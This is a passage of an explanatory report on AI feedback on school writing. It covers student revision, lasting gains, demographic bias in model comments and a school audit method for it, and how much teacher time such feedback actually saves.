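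Students who revise after feedback don't always improve. Bühler and colleagues describe a study in which 937 German students in grades 7 to 9 received automated feedback and were told to revise. Twenty percent changed nothing, 47 percent revised without improving, and only about a third improved.

Bühler and colleagues studied a year's use of PEER, a free German website where students in grades 1 to 13 can submit a text and get comments from one of OpenAI's older models. Most use was voluntary and unsupervised. Only 15.5 percent of students went through more than one round of feedback, though those who seek out feedback might be expected to make more use of it. The share who revised must be higher, because a student could read the comments once, improve the text and never resubmit it.

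Of the 2,800 texts that students resubmitted, 19.3 percent scored higher at the end, 67.3 percent scored the same and 13 percent scored lower. OpenAI's o1 did the scoring. An imprecise scorer will raise some scores and lower others by chance, so the gap of about 6 percentage points between the shares that rose and fell is a better guide to real improvement than the 19.3 percent. This study had no control group either, and teachers, parents or classmates may have helped with the revisions.

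The students with the weakest first drafts seemed to gain most. Texts that first scored 1 or 2 out of 5 rose by 0.39 on average, and those that first scored 4 or 5 fell slightly. Bühler and colleagues conclude that AI feedback helps weaker drafts more. Some of this pattern would appear even if the feedback didn't help, because a text that scored low partly through bad luck will tend to score higher the next time. Scoring a few hundred unchanged texts twice would show how much of the 0.39 is luck.

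How much students rewrote had no meaningful relation to how much their scores rose. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of whether feedback is working, though it is informative when students make no edits.

#### Which comments students use

Helm and Hesse report a comparison in high schools in which students acted on 86 percent of an AI's comments on surface matters such as grammar but only 32 percent of its comments on meaning. This makes the models' tendency to correct mechanics a bigger problem. A student can accept a spelling correction in a second, but has to go back to the sources to act on a comment like "find a fact that shows the company's losses."

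Some students would act on a harder comment if they knew how. No More Marking retells a story from Dylan Wiliam, a British researcher on assessment, about a student who was told to make his scientific investigations more systematic. When asked what he would do differently, the student said he didn't know, and that if he had known how to be more systematic, he would have done it the first time.

Helm and Hesse argue that researchers pay too much attention to the quality of AI comments and too little to the lessons around them. They propose that students write a draft, get AI comments and revise alone. The students would then compare comments and changes with a partner, discuss as a class which comments were good, and revise again. They think teachers would need to explain the comments to primary pupils, who may not be able to read them unaided. Their opinion article reports no trial of this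 sequence. The sequence resembles what Tang did with her class, which produced one of the most improved pieces in that year's project, but the company picked that piece because it had improved.

Class discussion also takes time, so a school that adopts AI feedback to save teachers an evening of marking may have to use some of the time saved for a lesson about the comments.

### When better comments don't produce better revisions

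Ratings of comments may not reliably predict how well students revise, as the trial of stepwise reasoning in *Generative AI offers more but students revise less* suggests. The researchers randomly assigned 70 graduate students to receive comments from a teacher, from a model given a plain request, or from the model using stepwise reasoning. They rated the comments and the essays with a guide based on Stephen Toulmin's account of the parts of an argument.

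The stepwise comments got the highest ratings, yet the teacher's lower-rated comments led to comparable gains.

One possible reason is that a rating guide built around the parts of an argument favors comments that cover all the parts, while a student may find one well-chosen remark easier to use. Another is that students may have taken the teacher's comments more seriously because they came from a teacher.

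The study is too small to show that the quality of comments doesn't matter. With about 23 students in each group, a difference between two groups would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant, so better comments could have added 0.3 or 0.4 without the difference reaching significance. The students were also adults on graduate courses, and the result is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues, in which trainee teachers made more use of better feedback. The trial does more or less rule out the idea that higher-rated comments always lead to much better writing.

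### Whether anyone will read it

Students may also write with less care if they think no person will read their work. Doyle, Nash and colleagues (2025), in *'They want You to Read Their Work'*, interviewed 12 teachers in England and held two group discussions with a total of nine students aged 13 to 17. The phrase in the title came from a secondary teacher, who thought students would stop investing in their work if it went through an AI marker. One student likewise described how demotivating it is to know that "no one's ever going to check it".

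One student said that a teacher with 30 pieces to mark in a couple of days might rush, and that an AI could be more thorough. Others doubted that software could know them as a teacher does after months of lessons.

The study involved only nine students, and none had used the tool. They heard a description of a prototype that commented on much younger children's spelling, punctuation, grammar and vocabulary. A member of school staff was in the room, which might have discouraged them from saying that they didn't care whether teachers read their work. Their worry is plausible, but the study can't show how common it is or whether it would change how hard students work.

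Doyle and colleagues' result need not conflict with the German trial, where AI comments raised motivation, because the two studies made different comparisons. The German tenth-graders were more motivated by AI comments than by no comments, after one essay, while Doyle and colleagues' students were imagining a school where AI comments had replaced the teacher's. Students could easily prefer AI comments to none but still prefer a teacher's. If so, AI feedback would raise motivation on drafts that a teacher would never have read and lower it on drafts that a teacher used to read. A trial could test this by giving all students the same AI comments and telling only half that their teacher will read the final version.

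A teacher at a special primary school raised a different objection, which applies to written comments from any source. She said her pupils "never read" written feedback and needed a response during the lesson.

### Writing the next piece alone

Schools ultimately want feedback to improve students' later writing, but there is little evidence on whether AI feedback does this. The German trial is again the best place to start, because its students went on to write a second essay on a new topic. Chen and colleagues report that those who had received AI comments on the first essay did 0.13 better on the second, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.259).

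That isn't significant, but it doesn't mean that the students learned nothing. A p-value of 0.259 corresponds to an effect 1.13 standard errors away from zero, so the standard error was about 0.13 / 1.13 ≈ 0.115. The range of effects that fit the data is then:

0.13 ± 1.96 × 0.115, or roughly −0.10 to 0.36

The true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to as large as the usual effect of feedback on a revised draft. It is unreasonable to expect much more from a single round of comments. A teacher's comments on one essay might not have noticeably improved the next one either.

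More can be learned by pooling studies, with the usual cautions about what gets published. *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026) combined 33 studies of secondary and university students, covering older software as well as LLMs, and found an average effect of 0.36. It then separated surface features, such as spelling and grammar, from deeper ones, such as structure and content:

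| Outcome | Soon after the feedback | At a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Deeper features | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The gains in spelling and grammar had vanished by the later test, as one would expect if students accept corrections without learning the rule. The gains in structure and content lasted and even seemed to grow. The growth is surprising, and may only mean that a few favorable studies included a later test. Still, the difference is another reason to ask a model for comments on the argument, since the corrections that models tend to give seem to have the least lasting effect.

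The paper also describes the transfer to new writing tasks as small. The effects of Grammarly's and Pigai's feedback were statistically significant, while the effect of ChatGPT's wasn't. The differences between the tools weren't significant either, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT is worse. The pooled studies end in 2024, so probably few of them tested ChatGPT, and none could have used a current model.

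Two university studies that Chen and colleagues describe differ on whether the benefit of GPT-4's feedback lasts. Beginners in programming did better on their exercises while GPT-4 explained their errors, but nearly all of the benefit disappeared when the researchers switched it off. In the other study, 269 trainee teachers wrote about a classroom case and received either GPT-4's comments on their own answer or a standard explanation by an expert. Those who received GPT-4's comments justified their decisions a little better on a new case, but their decisions were no more accurate. The explanations of errors may have solved the programmers' immediate problem, while the trainee teachers had to work out for themselves how to apply a comment to a case they hadn't seen.

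How students work through feedback may matter more than who wrote it. Yan (2024) compared four ways for learners of English as a second language to process feedback, some alone and some with other people. Learners who worked alone improved their drafts the most, but those who went through the comments with a teacher made the most progress on a new piece of writing after the feedback had ended. If that holds for school students, a school that judges AI feedback by revised drafts could choose an arrangement that teaches students less.

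A better redraft doesn't necessarily show that a pupil has become a better writer. In the first version of one child's story from No More Marking's project, a girl called Eliza "woke up to a loud bang". In the second, she "was jolted awake by a thunderous bang", and the sentence was no longer a run-on. The second version is clearly better, but ChatGPT had given some pupils in that class improved versions of their own sentences, so the new wording may not have been the child's own. Even a child who thought of "jolted" unaided might not use it in the next story.

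In *Can AI assist the Comparative Judgement of primary writing?*, No More Marking also asks whether the improvement will last to the next assessment, and says that it doesn't know. Following the pupils is hard because they leave for secondary school soon after Year 6.

A trial would need about 950 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.13, by a common rule of thumb (16 divided by the square of the effect). It would need more if whole classes or schools were assigned together. Few researchers can recruit that many students, but No More Marking's latest redraft round had more than four times the total of about 1,900. Running the same project with Year 5 pupils, and giving half of them no feedback reports until they had written their next piece, could probably show whether the effect of the feedback lasts.

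## Whether every student gets equally useful feedback

A class can improve on average while some of its students get weaker comments than the rest. Steiss and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was less accurate on strong essays, but found no significant difference in quality between its feedback to English learners and to other students. In that study, though, the model received no description of the writers. School software may hold a student's name, language status and past results, and a company that sells "personalized" feedback has a reason to give its model that information.

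### The same essay with a different label

*Marked Pedagogies* is the most direct test of what happens then. Tan and colleagues had four models comment on 600 persuasive essays by US eighth-graders (aged about 13 to 14). Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models from Meta. Tan and colleagues instructed them to write comments that would "best address the student's needs".

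The researchers then ran every essay 12 more times, adding one sentence about the writer each time, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class". The others described the student as White, Hispanic, Asian, male, female, motivated, above or below the class's academic standards, an English learner, or having a learning disability. This produced 31,200 sets of comments (600 × 13 × 4). The essay stayed the same, so any consistent change in the comments came from the added sentence.

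To find the changes, the researchers pooled the comments for each label and looked for words that were unusually common in them. They compared the Black, Hispanic and Asian labels with the White label, female with male, and the English learner and learning disability labels with no label.

Say "evidence" appears 200 times in 100,000 words of comments to students labelled White, and 100 times in 100,000 words to students labelled Black. (These counts are invented.) The odds of meeting the word are twice as high in the first pool. The natural logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds ratio, is about 0.69, and its standard error is roughly √(1/200 + 1/100) ≈ 0.12:

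*z* = 0.69 / 0.12 ≈ 5.7

A word that appears four times in one pool and twice in the other has the same ratio but a *z* of only 0.8, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers kept words with a *z* beyond 1.96 and at least 30 appearances, and their formula also shrinks the estimated differences for rare words. They dropped words about the essay topics, kept words that stood out in more than one model, and listed the top 20 for each label.

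Finally, they measured what percentage of the words in the comments came from each list, leaving out topic words and common words like "the".

| Label | Some of the words on its list | No label | With the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below standards | spelling, unclear, avoid | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| English learner | spelling, verb, mistake | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | help, easier, shorter | 3.3% | 6.6% |
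| Black | powerful, stereotype, excellent | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | respect, academic, polished | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, wonderful | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love | 5.8% | 10.1% |

The Black label had the largest proportional effect, an increase of 180 percent, but that is a rise from about one word in a hundred to three. Some increase was guaranteed, because the researchers chose these words for being more common with the label. The White label also raised the share of words from the "Black" list, from 1.0 to 1.4 percent, so mentioning either race seems to make the comments refer more to identity.

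When a student was labelled an English learner, GPT-4o often wrote comments like "The correct spelling is 'technology'." With no label, it was more likely to write "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim." Students labelled Hispanic also got more corrections of their English, although that label doesn't indicate how well a student knows the language. A comment to a student labelled Asian advised capitalizing "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail".

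Students labelled Black or female got warmer feedback. One labelled Black read "Your personal story is powerful!", and one labelled female read "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" The words "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" all appeared less often in feedback to students labelled Black than in feedback to those labelled White. Students labelled as exceeding standards got more advice on the argument, such as "Consider expanding on this thought to address potential counterarguments."

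Tan and colleagues conclude that students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. That is probably right for most of these labels, but the method counts words, not criticisms, and the word lists don't support some of the claims made about the results. They write in their discussion that the comments to students labelled Black assumed limited English, yet "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were among the words used less often with that label. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, reports that "unmotivated" students got more basic edits to spelling and grammar, but "correct" and "grammatical" were more typical of comments to "motivated" students.

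The top words for race and gender overlapped by only 24 to 38 percent between the two assignments, compared with 63 to 72 percent for labels about achievement, learning needs and motivation. Many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms, but the same stereotypes may not appear in comments on a lab report or a ghost story.

### Why less criticism is a loss

Suppose two students hand in the same paragraph about the bus company's losses. One is told to find a fact in the timeline that proves the loss, while the other is told that the point about Black passengers is powerful. The second student may feel encouraged but still doesn't know what to do next. Neither the students nor their teacher can tell from a single comment that anything is missing, because the pattern shows only when someone compares many comments.

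An English learner who gets mostly grammar corrections is also at a disadvantage, because gains in spelling and grammar seem to fade while gains in structure and content last. Students can also infer from corrections what others expect of them. In Scientific American's *Useful Feedback, More Than Praise, Helps Students Flourish*, the psychologist Camilla Griffiths argues that feedback which lets students do the work themselves signals a belief that they can do it. GPT-4o wrote "It should be 'looked'" to a student labelled as below standards, which left the student only to copy the correction.

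People often soften criticism to avoid discouraging a student, but a note expressing confidence in the student can also help. In one of the experiments in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014), a teacher returned critical comments on seventh-graders' essays with one of two handwritten notes. One said that the teacher had very high expectations and knew the student could reach them. The other said only that the comments were feedback on the paper. Among Black students, 71 percent revised their essays after the first note and 17 percent after the second. Only 44 students took part, and 11 Black students got the first note, according to Science News Explores' *For minority students to succeed, teachers need to earn trust*, so the true effect could be much smaller. An AI model could include the same note, but students might not believe it from software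 that has never met them.

Some adjustment to the student is good teaching. A student who is new to English, for example, may need help with verbs before help with counterarguments. Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, accepts this but points out that a teacher decides case by case from knowing the student, while the models treated everyone with the same label alike. Adjusting feedback is also much harder to justify by race or gender than by achievement, because a student's race doesn't indicate what the essay needs.

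### Whether teachers do the same

Teachers also soften their comments for some students. In *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias*, Kent Harber and other researchers asked white middle and high school teachers to comment on a deliberately poor essay by an invented student. There were 113 teachers, according to Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*, and they believed a real student would read their comments. They gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the writer was Latino. They did the same when they thought the writer was Black, but only if they lacked support from colleagues and school leaders.

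Mei Tan, the lead researcher on *Marked Pedagogies*, told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". This fits the extra praise, but the extra grammar correction seems to differ from the human bias in Harber's earlier experiments. That bias appeared in comments on an essay's content but not its mechanics, whereas the Hispanic label changed the models' comments on both.

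Nobody seems to have given teachers and models the same essays with the same labels describing the writers, so it isn't clear which of them treats students less equally. *Teacher Biases and AI*, a randomized experiment listed in the AEA RCT Registry, is designed to measure whether access to a chatbot changes teachers' biases, but in grading rather than in comments. Schools can hide a writer's identity from a model, which is an advantage over a teacher who already knows the student.

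### Whether a model can tell from the writing

Hiding a student's details from the model would be less useful if it could work them out from the essay. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess the gender and first language of US students in grades 6 to 12. It guessed gender for about 8 percent of essays and was right on about 92 percent of those. It guessed first language for about 99 percent and was right on about 82 percent.

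The second result is weak evidence that GPT-4o can tell native from non-native writers, because about 90 percent of the writers were native speakers of English and answering "native" every time would have been right more often than GPT-4o was. The exception was a set of essays on distance learning, in which a quarter of the writers were non-native. There GPT-4o was right 86 percent of the time, against 75 percent for always answering "native", so it has some ability to tell the two groups apart.

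GPT-4o scored the essays in a separate session. Among writers it had correctly identified as native or non-native, its scoring errors were about 0.2 points larger for the non-native writers, on a six-point scale. This may not be because it recognized them as non-native. Essays that read as non-native probably contain more unusual English, which could make them harder to score whoever wrote them.

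The way a student writes can also affect the comments, even if the model makes no guess about who the student is. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that all of them tended to continue texts written in African American English in standard American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred a standard continuation. The tests didn't cover feedback, but a model with that preference might well mark such a line as an error, even in a story where a character is speaking. This could happen without any label describing the student, and removing the student's name wouldn't prevent it.

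An essay's subject may also affect the score AI gives it. In a test reported on Punya Mishra's blog, five models from 2024 gave a passage a higher average score when it mentioned classical music than when it mentioned rap. The gaps ranged from 0.1 to 2.2 points out of 100, and only one was statistically significant.

### Newer models

*Marked Pedagogies* tested no model newer than Llama 3.3, which came out in 2024. The best evidence on newer models comes from Du, Borchers and Cukurova's *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), which covers only gender. They told six models that the writer was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex from a mixed school. Software then turned each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were.

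The difference between comments for John and Emily had an effect size of about 1.2 for the small Llama 3 model, 0.6 for GPT-4o mini and 0.2 for the newer GPT-5 mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no detectable difference. This suggests that developers can greatly reduce the effect of a stated gender, and that a school's choice of model matters.

It doesn't show that the newer models are fair. When the researchers changed male words in the essays to female ones (such as "cowboys" to "cowgirls"), the comments from all six models shifted by 0.26 to 0.29. Changing female words to male ones had no clear effect, which is hard to explain if the models simply treat essays about girls differently. The distances also don't show who got better comments. Du and colleagues say that girls got more directive feedback and boys more freedom to choose, but the figures for GPT-4o mini are close.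 Phrases that left the choice to the student made up 28 of every 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex.

None of this evidence covers whether the usefulness of a 2026 model's feedback varies with students' race, language status or disability, so a school that wants to know has to check for itself.

### An audit with ten essays

The method of *Marked Pedagogies* is simple enough for a school to copy on a small scale:

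1. Take ten old essays of mixed quality and remove the names.
2. Ask the model for comments on each one, using the school's usual instructions and a new chat every time.
3. Do exactly the same again. Models vary from one run to the next, and this shows by how much.
4. Run the essays a third time, adding one sentence about the student. Everything else must stay the same.
5. Shuffle the 30 sets of comments. A colleague who doesn't know which is which then counts the comments on argument or evidence, the comments on spelling or grammar, and the praise.

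The second run matters because a single comparison can mislead. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) shows ChatGPT giving one third-grade essay a higher score when the prompt included the word "White" than when it included "Black". That may be bias, but with only one essay, it could also be ordinary variation in the scores.

The results might look like these invented ones:

| Total for ten essays | No description | Second run | "The student is an English language learner" |
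|---|---|---|---|
| Argument or evidence | 21 | 19 | 11 |
| Spelling or grammar | 14 | 16 | 27 |
| Praise | 10 | 11 | 13 |

The number of criticisms barely changes (35, 35 and 38), so a school that counted only the total would see no problem. The type of advice changes a lot, far more than it does between the two runs without a description.

Each essay can also be compared with and without the label. If the label made no difference, an essay would be as likely to get more comments on argument with it as without it. The chance that at least nine of ten essays would change in the same direction is then 2 × (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰, or about 2 percent. The chance for at least eight is about 11 percent, so that result wouldn't be convincing.

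An audit of ten essays will detect only a large difference. If a label reduced the comments on argument in 60 percent of essays, the audit would find nine or more such cases only about 5 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues needed about 300 essays before their word lists settled. If ten essays show no clear difference, the label may still affect the feedback, but a clear difference is a good reason to stop sending the model that label.

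### What to tell the model about a student

Race, gender and motivation are easy to leave out of what the AI is told about a student, and names should be left out too. When Tan and colleagues replaced these labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, the wording of the comments still shifted, though the shifts were smaller and less consistent.

Language needs and disabilities are harder to handle, because they may affect what feedback a student can use. A teacher can describe the help instead of the student, with a prompt such as "Use short sentences and common words, and comment on the argument." Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she gives it her rubric and a goal. She might say that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should aim for four or five. That tells the model what to work on without inviting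 assumptions about the child who wrote the essay.

Leaving out details about the student makes the comments more equal but not necessarily good. Even with no label, 10.6 percent of the words in the comments came from the list for students below standards, compared with 6.4 percent when the student was labeled as above standards. So the instructions should ask for advice on the argument for every student.

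Even if a teacher types no personal details, the software may add them. The school should ask the supplier exactly what the software sends to the model with each essay, and include that information in the audit.

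## How much teacher time AI feedback saves

Schools consider AI feedback mainly because teachers are short of time, but writing good instructions, removing names and auditing the comments take up some of the time it is supposed to save. The net saving depends partly on how long a teacher takes to comment on an essay without AI.

### What a teacher's comment costs in minutes

The most quoted figure comes from a comparison with GPT-3.5. In *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students’ Writing*, Steiss and colleagues estimate that the human evaluators took about 20 to 25 minutes per essay. They base this on each evaluator spending 6 to 8 hours commenting on about 40 to 50 essays, after 3 hours of training, but those numbers don't work out to 20 to 25 minutes per essay.

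Commenting only: from (6 × 60) / 50 ≈ 7 minutes to (8 × 60) / 40 = 12 minutes

With training: from (9 × 60) / 50 ≈ 11 minutes to (11 × 60) / 40 ≈ 17 minutes

The published figure of 20 to 25 minutes an essay would make more sense if the 6 to 8 hours covered one class of 20 to 25 students, which works out at 14 to 24 minutes an essay. But Steiss and colleagues describe the usual load as two classes, or 40 to 50 essays. FutureEd's *The Potential of AI Feedback to Improve Student Writing*, a column that also ran in The Hechinger Report, repeats the figure without separating out the training.

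A rough calculation supports the lower figures. The twelfth-grade essays in the study by Liu and colleagues averaged 423 words, and instructors wrote about 190 words of comments on each. Someone who reads 200 words a minute and types 40 would need about 2 minutes to read the essay and 5 to type the comments, or 7 minutes in total, not counting time to think or reread.

Seven to 12 minutes therefore seems a fair range for an experienced person commenting on a few hundred words. This estimate rests on one study's totals and some assumed speeds, and the evaluators in that study weren't the students' own teachers. A class teacher may be quicker because they set the question and know the students, or slower because they are working late in the evening.

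A teacher with 110 students who spends 7 to 12 minutes on each essay needs 13 to 22 hours for one round of comments. At 20 to 25 minutes an essay, it would take 37 to 46 hours. A company that used the higher figures to advertise its software could claim to save teachers two to three times as much time as they actually spend.

### Work that a claimed saving can leave out

A model writes a comment in seconds, so it is tempting to count all of the teacher's minutes as saved. Several jobs remain, though, and some of them are new:

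- Getting the essay into the software. If students write by hand, somebody has to scan or photograph the pages and check that the software has read them correctly. A misread word can lead to a comment about a mistake the student never made.
- Preparing the rubric and instructions. Specialists in writing research and technology needed several rounds to settle on the instructions for GPT-3.5. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), a post by the UK body that supports colleges and universities with technology, warns that vague marking criteria lead to confused, unhelpful feedback.
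- Reading the essay anyway. A teacher can't tell whether a comment is accurate, or whether it picks the right problem, without knowing what the student wrote.
- Checking and editing. The teaching assistants at the University of Michigan who agreed with about 88 percent of an AI system's judgments still had to look at the rest to find the ones they disagreed with.
- Helping students use the comments. Steiss and colleagues want teachers to give students time to judge whether AI feedback is accurate and useful before acting on it, and to look over their shoulders now and then as they work with it.

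The table shows how the time for these jobs might add up for a class of 30 that writes by hand. The minutes per essay are invented, but they are based on a teacher who takes 9 minutes to read and comment on an essay.

| Job | Teacher feedback | Teacher-reviewed AI feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and rubric (30 minutes in all) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scanning | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading the essay | 2 | 2 | 0 |
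| Writing the comment | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking and editing | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Students' questions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total per essay | 10 | 8 | 4 |

AI feedback saves this teacher one hour for the whole class if the teacher reviews it, and three hours if not. So most of the three hours comes from the teacher no longer reading the essays or checking the comments, rather than from the model's speed at writing.

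The hour is also fragile. If checking and editing take 5 minutes an essay instead of 3, it disappears. If the students type their essays and the teacher already has a prompt that works, it becomes two hours. In general, reviewing a model's drafts saves time only if

*w* > *c* + *h* + *S*/*n*

where *w* is the time the teacher would have spent writing the comment, *c* the time spent checking and editing the draft, *h* the time spent scanning, *S* the set-up time for the assignment and *n* the number of essays. With the minutes in the table, the set-up pays for itself after 30 / (7 − 3 − 1) = 10 essays. With 5 minutes of checking, it takes 30 essays. A primary teacher with one class has fewer essays over which to spread the set-up than a secondary teacher who sets the same question to five.

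The time saved depends on *c*, the time a teacher spends checking the AI's draft feedback. Teachers who have never timed this will probably underestimate it, because checking a draft feels easier than writing one.

### A timed trial with teaching assistants

No published study seems to have timed schoolteachers commenting on essays with and without a model's drafts. The closest is *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial in a machine-learning course at a private US university in autumn 2025. The trial covered homework answers rather than essays.

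Eleven teaching assistants graded the homework using the instructors' rubrics. Comments were optional, and in earlier years assistants had rarely written them. The researchers added a button to the grading website that an assistant could press after grading an answer, to see either a draft comment by OpenAI's o4-mini or a message that there was no draft. The assistant could send the draft, edit it, ignore it or write something else.

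The study randomly assigned which students' answers came with drafts on the first question of each homework, and the two groups swapped on each question after that. One assistant graded all the answers to a given question, so the study compared the same grader's work with and without drafts. This strong design covered 2,828 answers from 88 students.

| Outcome | Change when there was a draft | 95 percent confidence interval |
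|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that got a comment | +10.8 percentage points | 8.6 to 13.0 |
| Length of comment, counting no comment as zero | +40 characters | 33 to 47 |
| Time after grading, all answers | +10.6 seconds | 2.4 to 18.8 |
| Time after grading, answers that got a comment | +25.4 seconds | −5.7 to 56.4 |

When the assistants had drafts, they commented more often and at greater length, which took them more time. They spent part of that extra time writing comments they would otherwise have skipped. Dividing the 10.6 seconds by the 10.8 percentage points gives about 98 seconds for each extra comment, but that figure also includes time spent on longer comments and on drafts that nobody sent.

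For a school that already expects a comment on every essay, the last row of the table is more relevant, because it leaves out the answers that got no comment. It shows no saving either. The best estimate is that each comment took 25 seconds longer with the drafts, though the confidence interval extends to a saving of 6 seconds. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the drafts changed which answers got comments, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Time per character didn't fall either.

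The assistants' accounts help explain where the time went. One said that it took longer to proofread a draft and check that the error it pointed out was real. Another sometimes found it faster to grade without a draft because the drafts needed rewording. The assistants also used fewer than one draft in five. They commented on 458 of the 1,410 answers that had drafts, and used the draft in 54 percent of those comments.

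The drafts did improve the feedback. Three experts compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which had started from a draft. They preferred the comment written with a draft in 65 pairs and the other comment in 4. Most preferences were mild, and the usual reason was that the comment was more specific. Students rated the two kinds as equally useful. The assistants said that, after reading the drafts, they would have given a lower grade to about 4 percent of the answers, and several described drafts that had pointed out errors they had missed.

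#### Whether essays would be different

Some features of the trial probably made using the drafts look slower than it would be in ordinary use. The assistants had to rate every draft for the researchers, so they may have read drafts they would otherwise have skipped, and the recorded time included this reading but not the rating. The assistants' comments were also short, and a teacher who normally types 190 words on an essay has more typing to save than an assistant who normally types a sentence or nothing.

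Other features would make essays harder. Each homework question had a model solution, which made it fairly quick to check whether a draft comment was right. An essay on the bus boycott has none, so the teacher has to judge whether the comment picks the most useful thing to work on. The researchers also built the software, wrote the instructions and tested them in advance, so the assistants did none of the set-up work in the table above. Timing began only after the assistants had read and graded each answer.

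The trial doesn't show whether drafts would save a schoolteacher time, but it makes a large saving seem unlikely if somebody checks the drafts properly.

The assistants also eventually used the drafts less. They used the draft in 60 percent of their comments on the first homework, 78 percent on the second, 43 percent on the third and 34 percent on the fourth. One said they stopped reading the drafts near the end of the term, when the grading just had to get done. The time saved or lost early in the school year may therefore not be a good guide to the time saved or lost later.

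### Checking properly or saving time

In 2025, Jisc set up a year-long pilot of AI in marking and feedback with UK colleges and universities. The institutions tried tools made for education as well as general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Jisc let them decide most of the details but required a person to oversee any AI marking or feedback.

That rule worked against the purpose of the pilot. Jisc describes a risk that staff would accept the model's view of a piece of work instead of forming their own, and that checking would shrink to a glance at the screen before clicking "next". One reason is that staff were using AI to reduce their workload, so they expected to be able to trust it. If they had to study both the student's work and the model's feedback closely, they might as well have written the comments themselves.

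Jisc's suggested solution is for the teacher to read the work and make notes before seeing the model's draft. The teacher then gives the model those notes and any objections to the draft, and the model writes a second version. Jisc thinks this can still save time if the teacher concentrates on how well the piece works overall and the model handles the criteria and the writing up. It may, but *c* in the formula is now larger, because the teacher reads the essay, makes notes, reads a draft, responds to it and presumably reads the second draft too. The published findings come from group sessions, feedback forms and conversations with staff, and include no timings.

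Times Higher Education was more pessimistic than Jisc. Its article *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) reports that human oversight may mean that AI marking saves no time in the long run. Tom Moule, who wrote Jisc's post, told the magazine that AI may let staff "do more with the same" by giving richer and more timely feedback. Similarly, the teaching assistants produced more feedback but saved no time.

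These were interim findings, and Jisc published a fuller report on 3 November. According to *Jisc's pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026), a post by Student Voice AI, which sells software for analyzing student surveys, the report describes AI as strongest at limited jobs such as expanding a teacher's notes and structuring feedback.

Having a model expand a teacher's notes would save typing, but the longer comments may not be needed. Suppose a teacher reads the paragraph about the bus company and writes "Strong reason, no proof. Look in the timeline." A 12-year-old could nearly act on that. A model could turn it into 80 polite words, but the teacher would have to check them and the student would have to read them. The short note is quicker, and it may also be better for a weak reader.

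A smaller drawback in the pilot was that running the same work through the software again gave slightly different feedback, according to Jisc's *Formative First* (2026). A teacher who dislikes one draft of the feedback and asks for another therefore has to check the new one from the beginning.

### Why planning lessons is different

The best evidence that a chatbot can save teachers time comes from lesson planning. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT* describes a randomized trial with 259 teachers in 68 secondary schools in England. Teachers in half the schools got ChatGPT and a guide to using it, to help them prepare science lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13). The other teachers agreed to avoid generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week planning those lessons and the other group spent 81.5, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31 percent.

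The 31 percent saving is almost too large for how little teachers used ChatGPT. They used it for about a third of these lessons, usually for one activity in each. If every lesson takes the same time to plan, those lessons account for about 27 of the 81.5 minutes of planning, and ChatGPT would have had to remove 93 percent of that time. More likely, teachers used it for the lessons that needed the most preparation, or the two groups differed in some other way. A real saving still seems likely, but it may be smaller than 31 percent. A panel of teachers saw no noticeable difference in quality between the two groups' materials, although it looked at only a limited sample.

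The teachers in this trial used ChatGPT to write quizzes, suggest activities and adapt existing materials, so the result may not apply to marking. A teacher who already knows the answers only has to check a quiz for 30 pupils once, but has to check comments for 30 pupils one by one, reading each pupil's writing first. If a quiz takes 20 minutes to write and 5 to check, drafting it with ChatGPT saves up to 15 minutes however many pupils take it, whereas the time needed to check comments grows with the number of pupils.

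Mistakes are also easier to correct in a lesson. If a quiz contains a wrong answer, someone in the class will often notice, and the teacher can correct it for everyone. A wrong comment on a piece of writing goes only to the student who wrote it, who may be the person least able to notice the mistake.

Some parts of feedback resemble planning, and a teacher might save time on those with little risk. For example, a teacher who reads a set of essays and finds that half the class gives reasons without evidence could ask a model for a weak paragraph for the class to improve together, or for an exercise on matching reasons to facts in the timeline. The teacher would need to check this material only once for the whole class.

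### What teachers say they save

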